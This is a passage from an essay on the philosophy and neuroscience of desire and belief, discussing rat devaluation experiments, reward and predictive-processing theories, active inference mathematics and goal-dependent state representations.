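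Matthen replies to Butlin in a footnote, attributing their disagreement to different views of what a derived desire is. He holds that a desire is derived only if someone reasons their way to it from a more general desire, and that nobody reasons their way to being hungry. This is a good reply to the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who thinks that hunger derives from a standing desire in the hypothalamus to keep the body's energy steady. It is a weaker reply to Butlin, whose argument concerns how hunger affects action rather than where it comes from.

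The dog example doesn't settle the matter either, because the food is right in front of the dog. In Balleine's 1992 experiments, newly hungry rats often opened the flap of the food tray but pressed the lever no harder. The lecture slides *preference aversion* conclude from these experiments that an animal can hunger for a food without desiring it, and vice versa.

If hunger by itself motivated an animal to do whatever it knew would lead to eating, those rats should have pressed harder, so the evidence favours Butlin for actions such as lever pressing. But when Matthen defines a desire by its effect on learning, he and Butlin seem to disagree mainly about the word "desire", since both accept that hunger makes food more rewarding. We can't easily tell from our own experience which of them is right. When a hungry person plans a meal at an unfamiliar restaurant, hunger may be motivating the plan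 directly, or the person may be relying on what they learned about eating when hungry from thousands of earlier meals.

### Desire as reward

Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly define desire by its role in learning. On their view, as Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, wanting something for its own sake means that the brain's reward system treats it as a reward. A reward, in this technical sense, is anything that triggers the kind of learning that makes the behaviour that produced it more likely to recur. A person can have such a desire while asleep, because it is a lasting feature of how the reward system is organised.

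One attraction of this theory is that it separates desires from mere tendencies to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, although he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on, and Arpaly and Schroeder's theory agrees if his reward system doesn't treat a playing radio as a reward.

The reward system learns from prediction errors, so it has to register both expected and received reward. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part that responds to received reward. Pober thinks they have chosen the wrong part. He imagines Homer, who remembers loving a certain chocolate bar as a child. As an adult, Homer sees the wrapper, his mouth waters and he buys the bar, but he finds it unpleasantly sweet. Since the bar turns out not to be a reward, their theory implies that Homer never wanted it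 that day. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it, but it seems more natural to say that he wanted the bar.

Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move you before you get what you want, but you receive the reward only when you get it. He cites a 1992 experiment in which monkeys earned apple juice by pressing a lever after a light blinked. At first, activity in the midbrain dopamine system rose when the juice arrived. After training, it rose when the light blinked and no longer rose when the expected juice arrived. Pober therefore identifies a desire for juice with the lasting state that makes the reward system respond to signs of juice.

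Rats that fell ill after drinking sucrose, and have not tasted it since, keep pressing for it even though it would now disgust them. Pober's version predicts this because it makes desire depend on the reward the rats expect, so they still want sucrose. If desire depended instead on the reward they would now receive, they would have stopped wanting sucrose, and their continued pressing would need some other explanation.

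But an expectation can look more like a belief than a desire. Arpaly and Schroeder reject the idea that desires are predictions, because predictions are true or false and desires are not. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, for example that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, but differ in what we should do with them. If the day turns out cloudy, we should give up the belief. If we had a machine that controlled the weather, we should use it to satisfy the desire.

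When a reward is worse than an animal expected, its reward system lowers the expectation, much as we should give up a belief that turns out to be false. The expectation also motivates the animal to get the reward, as a desire would. It therefore seems to have both directions of fit, which would make it a "besire". An animal could still store the facts about its actions separately from such a state, but its desire would then contain a prediction about how good the outcome will be.

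It is also unclear what makes such an expectation a desire for juice in particular. A model-free learner could store a high value for the light without any record that juice follows it. Pober avoids this problem by requiring a link in the brain between the sign and the reward it predicts. Activity in dopamine neurons when the light appears doesn't show that this link exists. An experimenter could test for the link by making juice unattractive to a monkey before showing it the light again. If the response to the light fell at once, the monkey's brain had probably linked the light to juice and not just to a stored value.

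The choice between the two versions matters for how we judge people with addictions. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that drugs inflate expected reward, so that some of an addict's motivation goes beyond what the addict desires. They think this makes the addict less blameworthy. If desires are expectations of reward, as Pober thinks, the extra motivation is part of the desire, and this argument for reduced blame fails. The neuroscientists whose data both sides use interpret those data differently.

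Some philosophers doubt that the reward system is the key to understanding desire. Lauria and Deonna, in their introduction to the essay collection *The Nature of Desire*, list the reward-system view among the field's "dogmas". Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that desires that involve feeling are quite distinct from goals, and that many philosophers confuse the two. If he is right, a theory of one may not explain the other.

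### Is the rat's knowledge general enough to be a belief?

Beliefs usually serve many purposes. If you believe that the corner shop sells milk, that belief can help you make tea, help a neighbour or guess where your flatmate has gone. A rat's knowledge of what its actions produce has some of this flexibility. Rats that learned about the chain while hungry could use this knowledge when thirsty, and rats in Bouton's experiments used what they knew about a lever even in a chamber where they had never pressed one.

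Shea and colleagues ask whether such knowledge has reusable parts, which they call concepts. They illustrate the question with ordering by number in a Chinese restaurant. The waiter writes "142" for Sichuan beef with rice and "147" for beef in oyster sauce with noodles. The chef can cook both dishes, but nothing in either number stands for beef. To find out how many portions of beef the order needs, the chef has to remember what each number means. If the waiter had written the order in words, the chef could count how many times "beef" appears.

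An animal might likewise represent a whole situation with a symbol that has no relevant parts. Suppose you find acorns under a particular oak when its leaves are golden-brown. Because you can think about the tree and its colour separately, you might search under the same oak when it is bare, or try another golden-brown tree. An animal with a single symbol for "this oak when golden-brown" would need further learning, or a broader symbol, to do either.

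Shea and colleagues suggest that this might explain why thirsty rats did not favour the action that earned sucrose until they had drunk sucrose while thirsty. If the rats had represented sucrose as a sweet, clear liquid, they could have used what they already knew about liquids and thirst. Shipley and Colwill's rats did favour weak sucrose without this experience, but a single symbol covering both water and weak sugar water could explain that. A detailed enough set of such symbols could produce almost any behaviour, so Shea and colleagues accept that no single test can show whether an animal has concepts.

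The bigger difficulty is that the rats may have known the relevant facts but not what sucrose was worth to them. Dickinson had the concept of watermelon, but he still looked for more the morning after he was sick. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes have the same limits. The rats' failure is therefore weak evidence about the form of their factual knowledge.

A better test would require an animal to combine facts without learning a new value. Shea and colleagues suggest that a monkey probably has a concept of another individual if it learns several facts about that individual at different times and only later combines them for some purpose. In people, they propose looking at the inferior frontal gyrus, a brain region that helps to process grammar. Koechlin and Jubault (2006) found that this region was more active when people switched between rules for responding than when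 they carried out a simple sequence of movements.

Koechlin and Jubault think the region handles actions organised in a hierarchy, whereas Shea and colleagues think it may combine concepts. They predict that people will apply what they learn more widely when this region is active during learning, and that people encouraged to solve a task without concepts will show the same limits as the rats.

Papineau thinks animals can represent facts and draw some inferences from them but not others. He would therefore not deny that the rat represents facts merely because it can't combine them freely. On this view, we should ask which inferences a particular animal can make, rather than whether it has beliefs at all.

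### Acting for reasons

People can also recognise their reasons as reasons. Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* gives the example of Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. He might do this because she likes lilies, or because she likes being given flowers of any kind. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson think Ashwin's state of mind determines which of these is his reason. Others, such as Ruth Millikan, think it depends on the conditions under which this sort of action normally succeeds.

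Butterfill argues that each side is right about a different kind of action. A rat can press a lever to get sucrose without any idea that its action is reasonable. Some human actions make sense only if we consider what the person regards as a reason. For example, Tom overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, although he knows bad driving won't impress her. His action is irrational because it conflicts with his own view of what would work.

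Butterfill infers that the rat acts for a purpose from the fact that, after sucrose has made it ill, it keeps pressing the lever until it encounters sucrose again. In his simplified description, the rat encounters the sucrose by pressing, so a stimulus-response learner would behave in the same way. Balleine and Dickinson's procedure avoids this problem because the rats tasted the sucrose again before an extinction test.

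Their results are good evidence that the rat uses knowledge of what pressing produces, but not that it regards this knowledge as a reason to press. To show that, we would need signs that an animal evaluates its own grounds for acting, for example by checking whether the lever still works before working hard to reach it. Even then, the animal might have learned to check only because checking had been useful in the past.

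## Why would an agent have two kinds of state rather than one?

Whatever we call the rat's two states, the rat must store both and combine them before it can act. An animal could avoid this work with a single state that both registers a circumstance and triggers the right response. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that people and many other animals have such states. She named them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

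### States that describe and direct

When a hen finds food, it calls to its chicks, and they come and eat. Millikan holds that the call is directive, because its biological function is to bring the chicks to the food. It is also descriptive, because it can serve this function properly only if there is food where the hen is calling. The call presumably leads straight to the chick's movement, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food over there, consulting its desire to eat and concluding that it should go.

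The honeybee's dance is similar, since it both indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there. Bees may also mark the nectar on an internal map of their surroundings. If a bee only ever uses the mark to fly to that spot, Millikan counts the mark as a fused state too. The mark would be purely descriptive only if the bee could also use it for something else.

Millikan thinks a fused state is more primitive than a belief or a desire, rather than a combination of the two. An animal that represents facts and goals separately must be able to work out what to do from both together before either is any use to it. Evolution often turns one multipurpose structure into several specialised ones, so Millikan expects beliefs and desires to have come later than fused states.

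Fused states can also avoid duplication. Suppose you intend to be in Leeds on Tuesday. The intention leads you to buy a ticket and also guides your other plans, so you don't agree to have lunch at home that day. Millikan suggests that the brain uses one representation for both purposes, since a second copy would waste space.

### What separate states save

A fused state becomes a handicap when needs change. Suppose the hen has found food beside a puddle, and one of the chicks is full but thirsty. That chick would benefit from going to the hen, but the call only prompts it to come and eat. Natural selection could make full chicks ignore the call, but then the thirsty chick would not respond at all. To use the call to find water, the chick would need a second fused state linking the call to drinking, and another for every other need that the place could meet.

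The number of fused states grows quickly. Imagine an animal that lives along a river with ten landmarks, numbered from 1 at the downstream end to 10 at the upstream end. Each of its ten needs sends it to a different landmark, such as landmark 1 for water. With only fused states, the animal needs 10 × 10 = 100 rules, one for each combination of landmark and need, such as "at landmark 3 and thirsty, walk downstream".

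If the animal represents its position and its goal separately, it needs only ten representations of each kind and a way to combine them. It walks upstream if the goal's number is higher, walks downstream if the goal's number is lower, and stops if the numbers match. Separate states are also easier to revise.

| Situation | Fused states | Separate states |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 rules | 10 positions, 10 goals and one way of combining them |
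| The water at 1 dries up, and the animal has to drink at 8 | 8 rules change | 1 goal changes |
| The animal acquires an eleventh need | 10 new rules | 1 new goal |

Having two kinds of state saves storage only if the animal has a simple way to combine them. If the best response to each combination were unrelated to the others, the animal would still have to store a hundred responses.

### Belief-like states as decoupled representations

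Philosopher Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) gives an influential account of why belief-like states evolved. Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) explains that Sterelny starts from detection systems, which produce one response to one cue. For example, when hair cells on a cockroach's head detect a gust of air, the cockroach runs away. This takes few resources and works well as long as enough gusts come from predators.

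A single cue is less useful when other animals can fake it. Some fireflies find mates by approaching a particular pattern of flashes, and predators lure them by producing the same pattern. One solution is to rely on several cues, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. For example, to recognise cuckoo eggs in their nests, reed warblers consider an egg's size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby.

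An animal can also respond to the same thing in several ways, which Sterelny calls response breadth. When it notices a predator, it might flee, approach or carry on more watchfully. Sterelny calls an internal state with both features a decoupled representation. Such a state is belief-like because it tracks something in the world without having the function of producing any particular behaviour.

In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) doubts that response breadth is the right test. In one of Sterelny's examples, a vervet monkey that sees a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. But the monkey might have separate states for an eagle that is nearby, far away or in between, each tied to a single response.

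Papineau would instead call a state decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motivational states. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree might rest in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry. We would still need to check that the same state guides both actions, since the sight of shade might prompt the animal to rest while the sight of fruit prompts it to climb. Frogs seem to use separate states for different actions in this way, since damage to their visual system can affect their ability to catch prey separately from their ability to avoid obstacles. If Papineau's test is right, an animal can't have belief-like states unless it also has motivational states for them to combine with.

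In *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, Christensen (2009) argues that Sterelny's definition doesn't capture belief-like representation at all, and that decoupled representations, properly understood, are everywhere among multicellular animals. Sterelny suspects that they may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's minds. Temperature regulation shows how Sterelny's definition could include too much. A signal that combines information from many receptors in the skin can lead an animal to shiver, huddle with others or move into the sun. The signal has several inputs and several outputs, but it would be odd to call it a belief. Papineau's test would exclude it because all these responses serve the same need.

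A rat's knowledge that pressing a lever brings food is a harder case. Free food normally makes rats press less, but Dickinson found that they keep pressing if a brief flash comes before each free delivery, as if they attributed the free food to the flash. Sterelny and Papineau both deny that this knowledge is decoupled, because the rats have only ever used it to press levers. Papineau suspects it is just a tendency to press when hungry. Devaluation shows that the food's value can change while this knowledge stays the same, but not that the rat can use it for any other action. So a representation can be separate from value and still be tied to one kind of behaviour.

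### Do the same reasons apply to desires?

Sterelny thinks most animals have little need for preferences, by which he means representations of goals in the outside world that an animal can reason about how to reach. Predators and rivals gain by sending misleading signals, but the parts of an animal's body all benefit when the animal does well. Natural selection should therefore make the body's signals of its own needs clear and trustworthy, so that thirst can simply drive the animal to drink. If two drives conflict, a built-in order of priority can decide which one wins.

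A fixed order of priority sometimes works well. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) gives the example of sea slugs, which release a hormone that suppresses feeding while they lay eggs. This stops them from eating their own eggs without their needing to represent the eggs as bad food.

But Spurrett argues that the body's signals can mislead without deceit. Artificial sweeteners set off sugar receptors, and the response of salt receptors depends on how much sodium the body already contains. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine these uneven signals to work out whether the body is cold. Animals may therefore need robust tracking for their own needs as well as for predators.

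Even a perfectly clear signal of need doesn't determine what an animal should do. A cold animal could shiver, huddle or move somewhere warmer, and these options differ in how much energy and time they take and how dangerous they are. A strict order of priority among needs handles such trade-offs badly. Suppose hunger always outranks thirst, and an animal that is slightly hungry and very thirsty has to choose between a berry worth 1 to it and a pool worth 9. It will go to the berry, whereas an animal that compares the two values will go to the pool. Spurrett concludes that animals with many possible actions can benefit from preferences, meaning states that rank the available actions by expected return on a common scale.

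Spurrett means something more modest by "preferences" than Sterelny does, so the two disagree less than they first appear to. Papineau also doubts that drives and preferences are sharply distinct. Sterelny points out that chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries while mating, apparently to avoid attracting attention, and takes this as a sign that they don't simply obey their strongest drive. Papineau replies that any animal should be able to act on two motives at once if they don't require incompatible behaviour. When the motives conflict, the animal can act on only one, whatever kind of motivational system it has.

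### Could preferences have come first?

Philosophers have written more about the evolution of belief-like states than of desire-like ones. Ward (2026) similarly complains that philosophical work on representation takes states about what the world is like as its standard example. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that preferences could have evolved before belief-like states. One kind of state could be useful without the other, just as tins were useful for storing food even though inventors patented them more than four decades before a general-purpose tin opener.

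Spurrett's main evidence is that model-free learners, which store only action values, can behave almost optimally in some problems. Spurrett calls this a kind of existence proof, because the stored values rank actions, as preferences do, although the learner has no decoupled representation of the world.

Animals also need a way to choose between actions because most of their limbs have several uses. A dog can't walk and scratch itself at the same time, so its nervous system has to resolve competing demands on the same muscles. The physiologist Charles Sherrington called the last point where this can happen the final common path. Either fixed reflexes or a comparison of values could resolve the conflict. When monkeys choose where to look, activity in the neural maps that control their eye movements varies with the reward they have learned to expect from each target, so at least some preferences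 seem to operate close to the muscles.

Spurrett argues that a belief-like state must be able to guide an animal even when whatever prompts that state is absent. A model-free learner has to register which situation it is in, and this can look like a belief, but it isn't enough by Spurrett's standard. Sea slugs, for example, can learn from reward, but nobody has found evidence that stored information guides them when its prompt is absent.

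This is a fair reply, though Spurrett also warns that some artificial learners are given knowledge that a real animal would have to acquire. A program that learns chess typically receives the exact position of every piece, so it never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight. Spurrett claims only that preferences could have come first, and finds the opposite order less promising because a model of the world is no use to an animal unless the model can affect behaviour.

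### Is a stored action value a desire?

Spurrett's existence proof depends on whether the numbers in a model-free learner are desire-like. Suppose pressing a lever for food has a stored value of 4 when a light is on. In Millikan's terms, this number has a directive function, since it makes the animal more likely to press. It is also descriptive, because it guides the animal well only if pressing in the light brings a return of about 4. The animal can't separate these two functions, so it can't correct the number directly when it stops wanting the food.

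A stored action value looks like a fused state. But whereas the hen's call, one of Millikan's examples, simply brings the chicks, a value of 4 for pressing leads to pressing only if no other available action has a higher value. Spurrett points out that an animal with several fused states will probably face conflicts between them, and that preferences would be an efficient way to resolve those conflicts. If each fused state acquired a strength on a common scale, the result would be stored action values.

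But a stored action value attaches to an action in a situation, whereas a desire-like state, in the sense used so far, assigns worth to an outcome. The learner's reward signal is a better candidate for a desire-like state. It registers how good the food is when the animal eats it, and it can change with hunger, but it affects what the animal does only by correcting the stored values afterwards. The existence proof therefore shows that an animal can usefully rank its actions without having beliefs. It doesn't show that an animal could choose an action for the sake of an outcome without representing what the action brings about, and it is hard to see how any animal could.

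Spurrett also wants preferences to respond to changing needs, so that a dehydrated animal ranks actions that lead to water higher. A model-free learner can do this by storing a separate value for each need, such as one for pressing when hungry and another for pressing when thirsty. But then ten circumstances and ten needs again require a hundred values for every action, and the animal has to learn each one by trying the action in that combination. Dickinson and Dawson's rats only had to drink the sucrose while thirsty, without practising the action that earned it in that state.

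### Flexibility or efficiency?

Sterelny assumes that belief-like states make behaviour flexible in a way that reflexes can't. The philosopher Armin Schulz argues in *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010) that an animal with only reflexes can be just as flexible. He thinks beliefs and desires evolved because they let animals do the same things with less cognitive work.

Schulz, in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, gives the example of a great ape deciding whether to join a coalition. Suppose it can recognise an attractive coalition in five ways and an offer to join in six, such as a hand gesture or an eye movement. It would need 5 × 6 = 30 direct rules to cover every combination. If it first forms one representation of an attractive coalition and another of an offer, it needs 5 + 6 = 11 links to form them and one rule for what to do when both are present.

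Grouping cues under one representation saves links only if the animal combines that representation with others or uses it for several responses. If an animal can detect a predator by sight, sound or smell and always responds by hiding, three direct links are enough. Representing the predator would take four links, three from the cues to the representation and one from there to hiding. The efficiency Schulz describes therefore depends partly on something like Sterelny's response breadth.

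Desire-like states save work in a different way. Schulz's chapter *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making* traces their benefits to patterns in how an animal reacts to the world, rather than patterns in the world itself. The animal on the river, for example, can work out each of its hundred responses instead of storing it, because they all follow the single pattern of moving towards the goal. *The benefits of rule following* (2013) presents this as the advantage of having desires, which let an animal follow explicit rules instead of memorising a large set of connections.

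Schulz accepts that such decisions are slower than reflexes and need more attention. They should therefore benefit an animal only when a few cues can't determine the right response, the animal can work out its response fairly easily, and its surroundings change often. Sterelny's account implies that they are useful in much the same environments, so comparing species that live in different surroundings may not show which account is right.

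In a review of Schulz's book *Efficient Cognition*, the philosopher Zoe Drayson questions how Schulz measures the work an organism must do to choose its behaviour. Schulz compares an organism that has 16 behavioural dispositions to "store and consider" with one that has only eight. But an animal with only reflexes doesn't consult a table before it acts, so its work is hard to compare with that of storing and manipulating representations. Without a common measure, we can't tell which kind of animal does less work. Some behaviour that seems to require calculation may need very little. The position of a female cricket's sense organs helps steer her towards a chirping mate, apparently without any internal representation of where the mate is.

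The contrast between efficiency and flexibility matters less for an animal that learns. A complete set of reflexes might make an animal as flexible as Schulz says, but the animal has to acquire those reflexes. Natural selection can supply them for situations that recur over many generations, but not for a two-action devaluation test, which neither the rat nor its ancestors have faced before.

Schulz concedes that some decisions about causes are hard to make by reflex, but thinks an animal that learned new reflexes quickly enough could mimic them. However, rats make such decisions in extinction tests, where both actions have the same result, so learning reflexes quickly can't explain their choice.

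## Does what an agent values shape what it represents?

Hungry people tend to view the things around them according to whether they are edible, and cold people may view the same things according to whether they would give off heat, as Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) point out in *States as goal-directed concepts*. One explanation, which we can call the influence claim, is that values influence which facts an animal learns. A hungry rat might learn where the food is and ignore the water, but what it learned would still be separate from how much it wanted the food.

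A more radical explanation, the single-state claim, is that the animal has no separate factual state, because whatever represents its circumstances also represents what it wants. Millikan posits fused states but isn't committed to this claim, since she thinks that people have beliefs and desires as well.

### Desires as predictions

The best-known defenders of the single-state claim support predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. The brain can revise a wrong prediction, or it can act to make the prediction come true, which theorists call active inference. On this theory, your brain raises your arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, and your reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive.

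An obvious objection to predictive processing is that an animal could avoid nearly all prediction errors by staying in a dark, quiet room. The usual reply is that animals never give up certain predictions, such as that their stomachs will be full. As an animal in a dark room gets hungrier, its prediction error grows, and it can reduce the error only by going out to eat. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, calls this version of the theory optimistic predictive processing. In *Beyond desire* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark defends a similar view, in which a single construct plays the role of both belief and desire.

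On this account, a prediction can move your hand only if it outweighs the evidence that your hand hasn't moved yet. The theory therefore assumes that the brain turns down its sensory signals until the movement is complete. But people can correct a reach that is disturbed partway through, so they seem to keep using those signals. Yon and colleagues argue that a prediction weighted this heavily can't also work as a belief, because giving it more weight means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. They accept that some levels of the brain may not separate belief-like from desire-like information, but not that this is true of every level.

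Colin Klein raises a different problem, which Junker and colleagues develop. Suppose you predict that you will drink water when you are thirsty. This prediction has to resist revision, or a long thirst would count as evidence against it and you would stop looking for water. But if you learn that the tap water is contaminated, you have to revise the prediction at once. Building that exception in from the start would require similar exceptions for everything else that might go wrong. If you have a separate desire, you can stop wanting tap water without changing your beliefs.

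A rat that stops pressing a lever after its food has made it ill has done something similar. A supporter of the single-state claim could add a rule that lets illness, but not hunger, revise the rat's prediction that it will eat the food. However, a rule that let ordinary evidence revise some predictions and only things like illness revise others would in effect sort them into beliefs and desires.

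### Preferences in the mathematics

In 2015 the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues introduced a version of active inference in which the agent compares plans before it acts. It gives each plan a score called its expected free energy, and favours plans with low scores:

expected free energy = risk + expected ambiguity

Expected ambiguity is higher when the agent's observations would be a poor guide to its actual situation. Risk measures how far the outcomes the agent expects from the plan differ from the outcomes it prefers. If Q(o) is the probability of outcome o under the plan, and P(o) is the probability that the agent's preferences assign to it, then

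risk = Σ Q(o) × ln[Q(o) / P(o)]

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes.

Suppose a thirsty rat can pull a chain, which brings a drink of sucrose with probability 0.8, or press a lever, which brings one with probability 0.2. The only outcomes are a drink and no drink. The rat can always tell which occurred, so there is no ambiguity and only risk matters.

To get P, we have to turn values into probabilities. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* does this with a softmax function, which makes the probability of each outcome proportional to e^(βr), where r is the outcome's value and β sets how strongly value counts. If a drink is worth 2.2, no drink is worth 0 and β is 1, the preferred probability of a drink is e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + 1), or about 0.9. The two risks are then

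chain: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

lever: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36

In this scheme, the logarithm of a plan's probability is proportional to minus its expected free energy (Krupnik, 2025, *Born to act*). If the constant of proportionality is 1, the rat pulls the chain about 79 per cent of the time.

If illness changes the value of a drink from 2.2 to −2.2, the preferred probability of a drink falls to 0.1 and the two risks swap places.

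| Action | Chance of a drink | Risk before illness | Risk after illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the chain | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Press the lever | 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.04 |

The rat now pulls the chain only 21 per cent of the time, although it still expects four in five pulls to bring a drink. It would therefore pass a devaluation test from its first choice.

These preferences differ somewhat from ordinary values. Before the illness, a second chain that always brought a drink would have a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, compared with 0.04 for the chain that sometimes fails. The rat would slightly prefer the unreliable chain, because its outcomes are closer to the preferred mixture of nine drinks in ten. An animal that simply wanted a drink would choose the reliable chain. Treating a desire as a probability can therefore affect behaviour, although raising β to 3 removes the problem here because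 the preferred probability of a drink rises to about 0.999.

### Has desire gone, or come back under another name?

Friston and colleagues describe a preferred outcome as one that the agent expects in advance to bring about. Junker and colleagues think the mathematics is evidence against the single-state claim, which this description resembles. In standard models, one table (A) stores which observations go with which situations, another (B) stores how situations change when the agent acts, and a third (C) stores the preferred outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers seeing red but only ever sees blue. It can learn from A and B that its world is blue while C still stores red as the preferred outcome, so its beliefs can differ from its preferences.

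Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, also defend the framework against the charge that it leaves out desire. They distinguish models of how the body carries out a movement, which need no desires, from models of how an agent decides what to do. The decision models have no term labelled "desire", but Smith and colleagues argue that some terms clearly represent what an agent desires and how strongly. In their simulations, an agent leaves a dark room for different reasons, and the framework separates the drive for information from the drive for reward.

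If this defence succeeds, the critics still get much of what they wanted. Yon and colleagues had said they would welcome a version of the theory that treated predictions about the world as belief-like and predictions about possible actions as desire-like, though they thought it would only partly achieve the aim of explaining everything as error reduction. Krupnik still thinks the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and defines desire as a series of inferences that begins with the agent's feelings and ends with its confidence in particular plans. But an agent whose confidence in a plan depends on preferred outcomes still needs some way to represent those outcomes.

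But storing preferences in their own table isn't enough to make them independent. In 2021 Noor Sajid and colleagues proposed that agents learn preferences the same way they learn facts, by counting what they observe. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and eats it from then on.

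Suppose the agent starts with a count of 1 for spaghetti and 1 for fish, then has spaghetti eight times and fish twice. It now expects spaghetti with probability 9/12 = 0.75. If its preferences follow the same counts, it also prefers spaghetti with probability 0.75, even if the spaghetti was terrible. The agent then represents facts and values separately, but neither can change without the other. In one of Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

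Friston also argues from the more general principle that anything that lasts will appear to predict its surroundings and reduce a quantity called free energy. Some supporters conclude that goals and rewards don't really exist. But if the principle is only that we can describe any lasting system this way, it applies to rocks and oil drops as well as rats. As Junker and colleagues point out, it would then leave open whether the mechanism inside a rat includes desires.

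### When goals decide what counts as a state

In the example of the chain and the lever, we assumed that the rat divides its world into "drink" and "no drink". How it divides the world affects what counts as a fact or a value. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe goals as separate representations that combine with knowledge of the world, and say that devaluation experiments rely on this. Their example of devaluation is moving the water in a maze to a new place. As with the rooms that swapped contents, whether this changes a value or a fact depends on whether the rat represents the place and the drinking as separate states.

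Amir, Niv and Langdon propose that an agent's goals determine how it makes these divisions. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century, who argued that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. If you want a drink, you might count quite different objects as cups because you could drink from any of them.

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) give the example of someone choosing between six routes to a park. If they care only about getting there, all six routes belong to one state. If they also want coffee, the routes that pass their favourite café form one state and the rest form another. The streets are the same, but the walker now has to distinguish between routes that they could previously treat as equivalent.

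The formal definition starts with an experience, which is a sequence of observations and actions. Each way of behaving makes some experiences more likely than others, and so produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal g ranks these distributions. If two of them rank equally, they belong to the same goal-dependent state, which Amir and colleagues call a telic state. They write the complete set of states as

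S_g = Δ(H) / ~_g

where Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences, ~_g means "equally good for goal g", and the slash means that we group together all the distributions that are equally good.

Suppose a hungry rat finds food 80 per cent of the time whether it turns left or right, but only 30 per cent of the time if it goes straight on. If the rat cares only about the chance of finding food, turning left and turning right belong to one telic state and going straight on to another. If the rat becomes thirsty and only the left turn leads to water, this grouping changes.

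Real animals can't detect tiny differences in probability, so the 2025 paper also lets an agent ignore differences below some threshold. This complicates the definition. With a threshold of 0.1, a chance of 0.80 is equivalent to 0.72, and 0.72 to 0.64, but 0.80 is not equivalent to 0.64, so the agent needs a further rule, such as fixed cut-offs, to sort its experiences into groups.

### Do rats have goal-dependent states?

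The 2023 paper applies the idea to an experiment in which rats sniffed an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sucrose. One odour meant the left well would deliver the sucrose, another meant the right, and a third meant either would. One well gave a larger drink or a shorter wait than the other, with no signal to indicate which, and the better well changed between blocks of trials.

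Amir and colleagues assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted sum of three differences:

g = β₁ × (large drinks − small drinks) + β₂ × (short waits − long waits) + β₃ × (right pokes − left pokes)

Each rat's weights were the ones that gave its actual choices the highest average score per trial, given that the squares of the weights had to add up to 1. The real rats had significantly larger weights for drink size and waiting time, but not for side, than simulated rats that faced the same odours and rewards but chose at random.

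For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, a rat that has had eight more large drinks than small ones, and equal numbers of short and long waits, scores 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. A rat that has had six more short waits than long ones, and equal numbers of large and small drinks, also scores 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If both rats have had the same number of trials, they are in the same telic state despite their different histories.

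The analysis gives good evidence that the rats preferred larger and earlier drinks, but it doesn't show that they represented these two histories as the same. A rat with ordinary stored action values, or with a detailed map of the task and a separate set of preferences, could have made the same choices and received the same weights. To test the proposal, experimenters would have to check whether rats confuse histories that are equally good for their goals, or learn less about the differences between them.

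The theory still needs facts as well as goals. Amir and colleagues start with a list of observations that includes "large drink" and "small drink" before any goal has grouped them, though they suggest that goals might shape these observations too. The 2025 paper also assumes that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and doesn't address how the agent acquires it. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent walks at random along a line and wants to finish in one region and avoid another. When the preferred region moves, the agent can't reach it with a small enough change in behaviour, so an algorithm adds an intermediate state. The goal and the states change, but the facts about how each way of walking affects the agent's final position stay the same.

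The brain evidence that Amir and colleagues cite has similar limits. For example, place cells in the hippocampus, which are active when an animal is in a particular location, represent goal locations more heavily. This supports the influence claim, but the cells still map the animal's surroundings, even if they show goals in more detail.

### World models that keep only value

Engineers can build an agent whose model of the world leaves out facts that don't help to predict value. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, learned to predict rewards, the values of positions and which moves to choose, but its training didn't require it to predict what the board would look like.

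In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues precisely defined when such a model is good enough. Suppose we choose a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states. Two models are value-equivalent for those sets if one step of a planner's usual calculation (immediate reward plus discounted future value) gives the same results in both models for every policy and every function.

In a maze, turning left might lead to pellets worth 6, turning right to sucrose worth 6, and going straight to an empty room. A model that only has to predict these values can treat the pellet room and the sucrose room as a single state worth 6. This model is smaller than a full model and just as useful for deciding where to go.

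But if illness makes pellets worthless, the smaller model has no record of which turn led to them.

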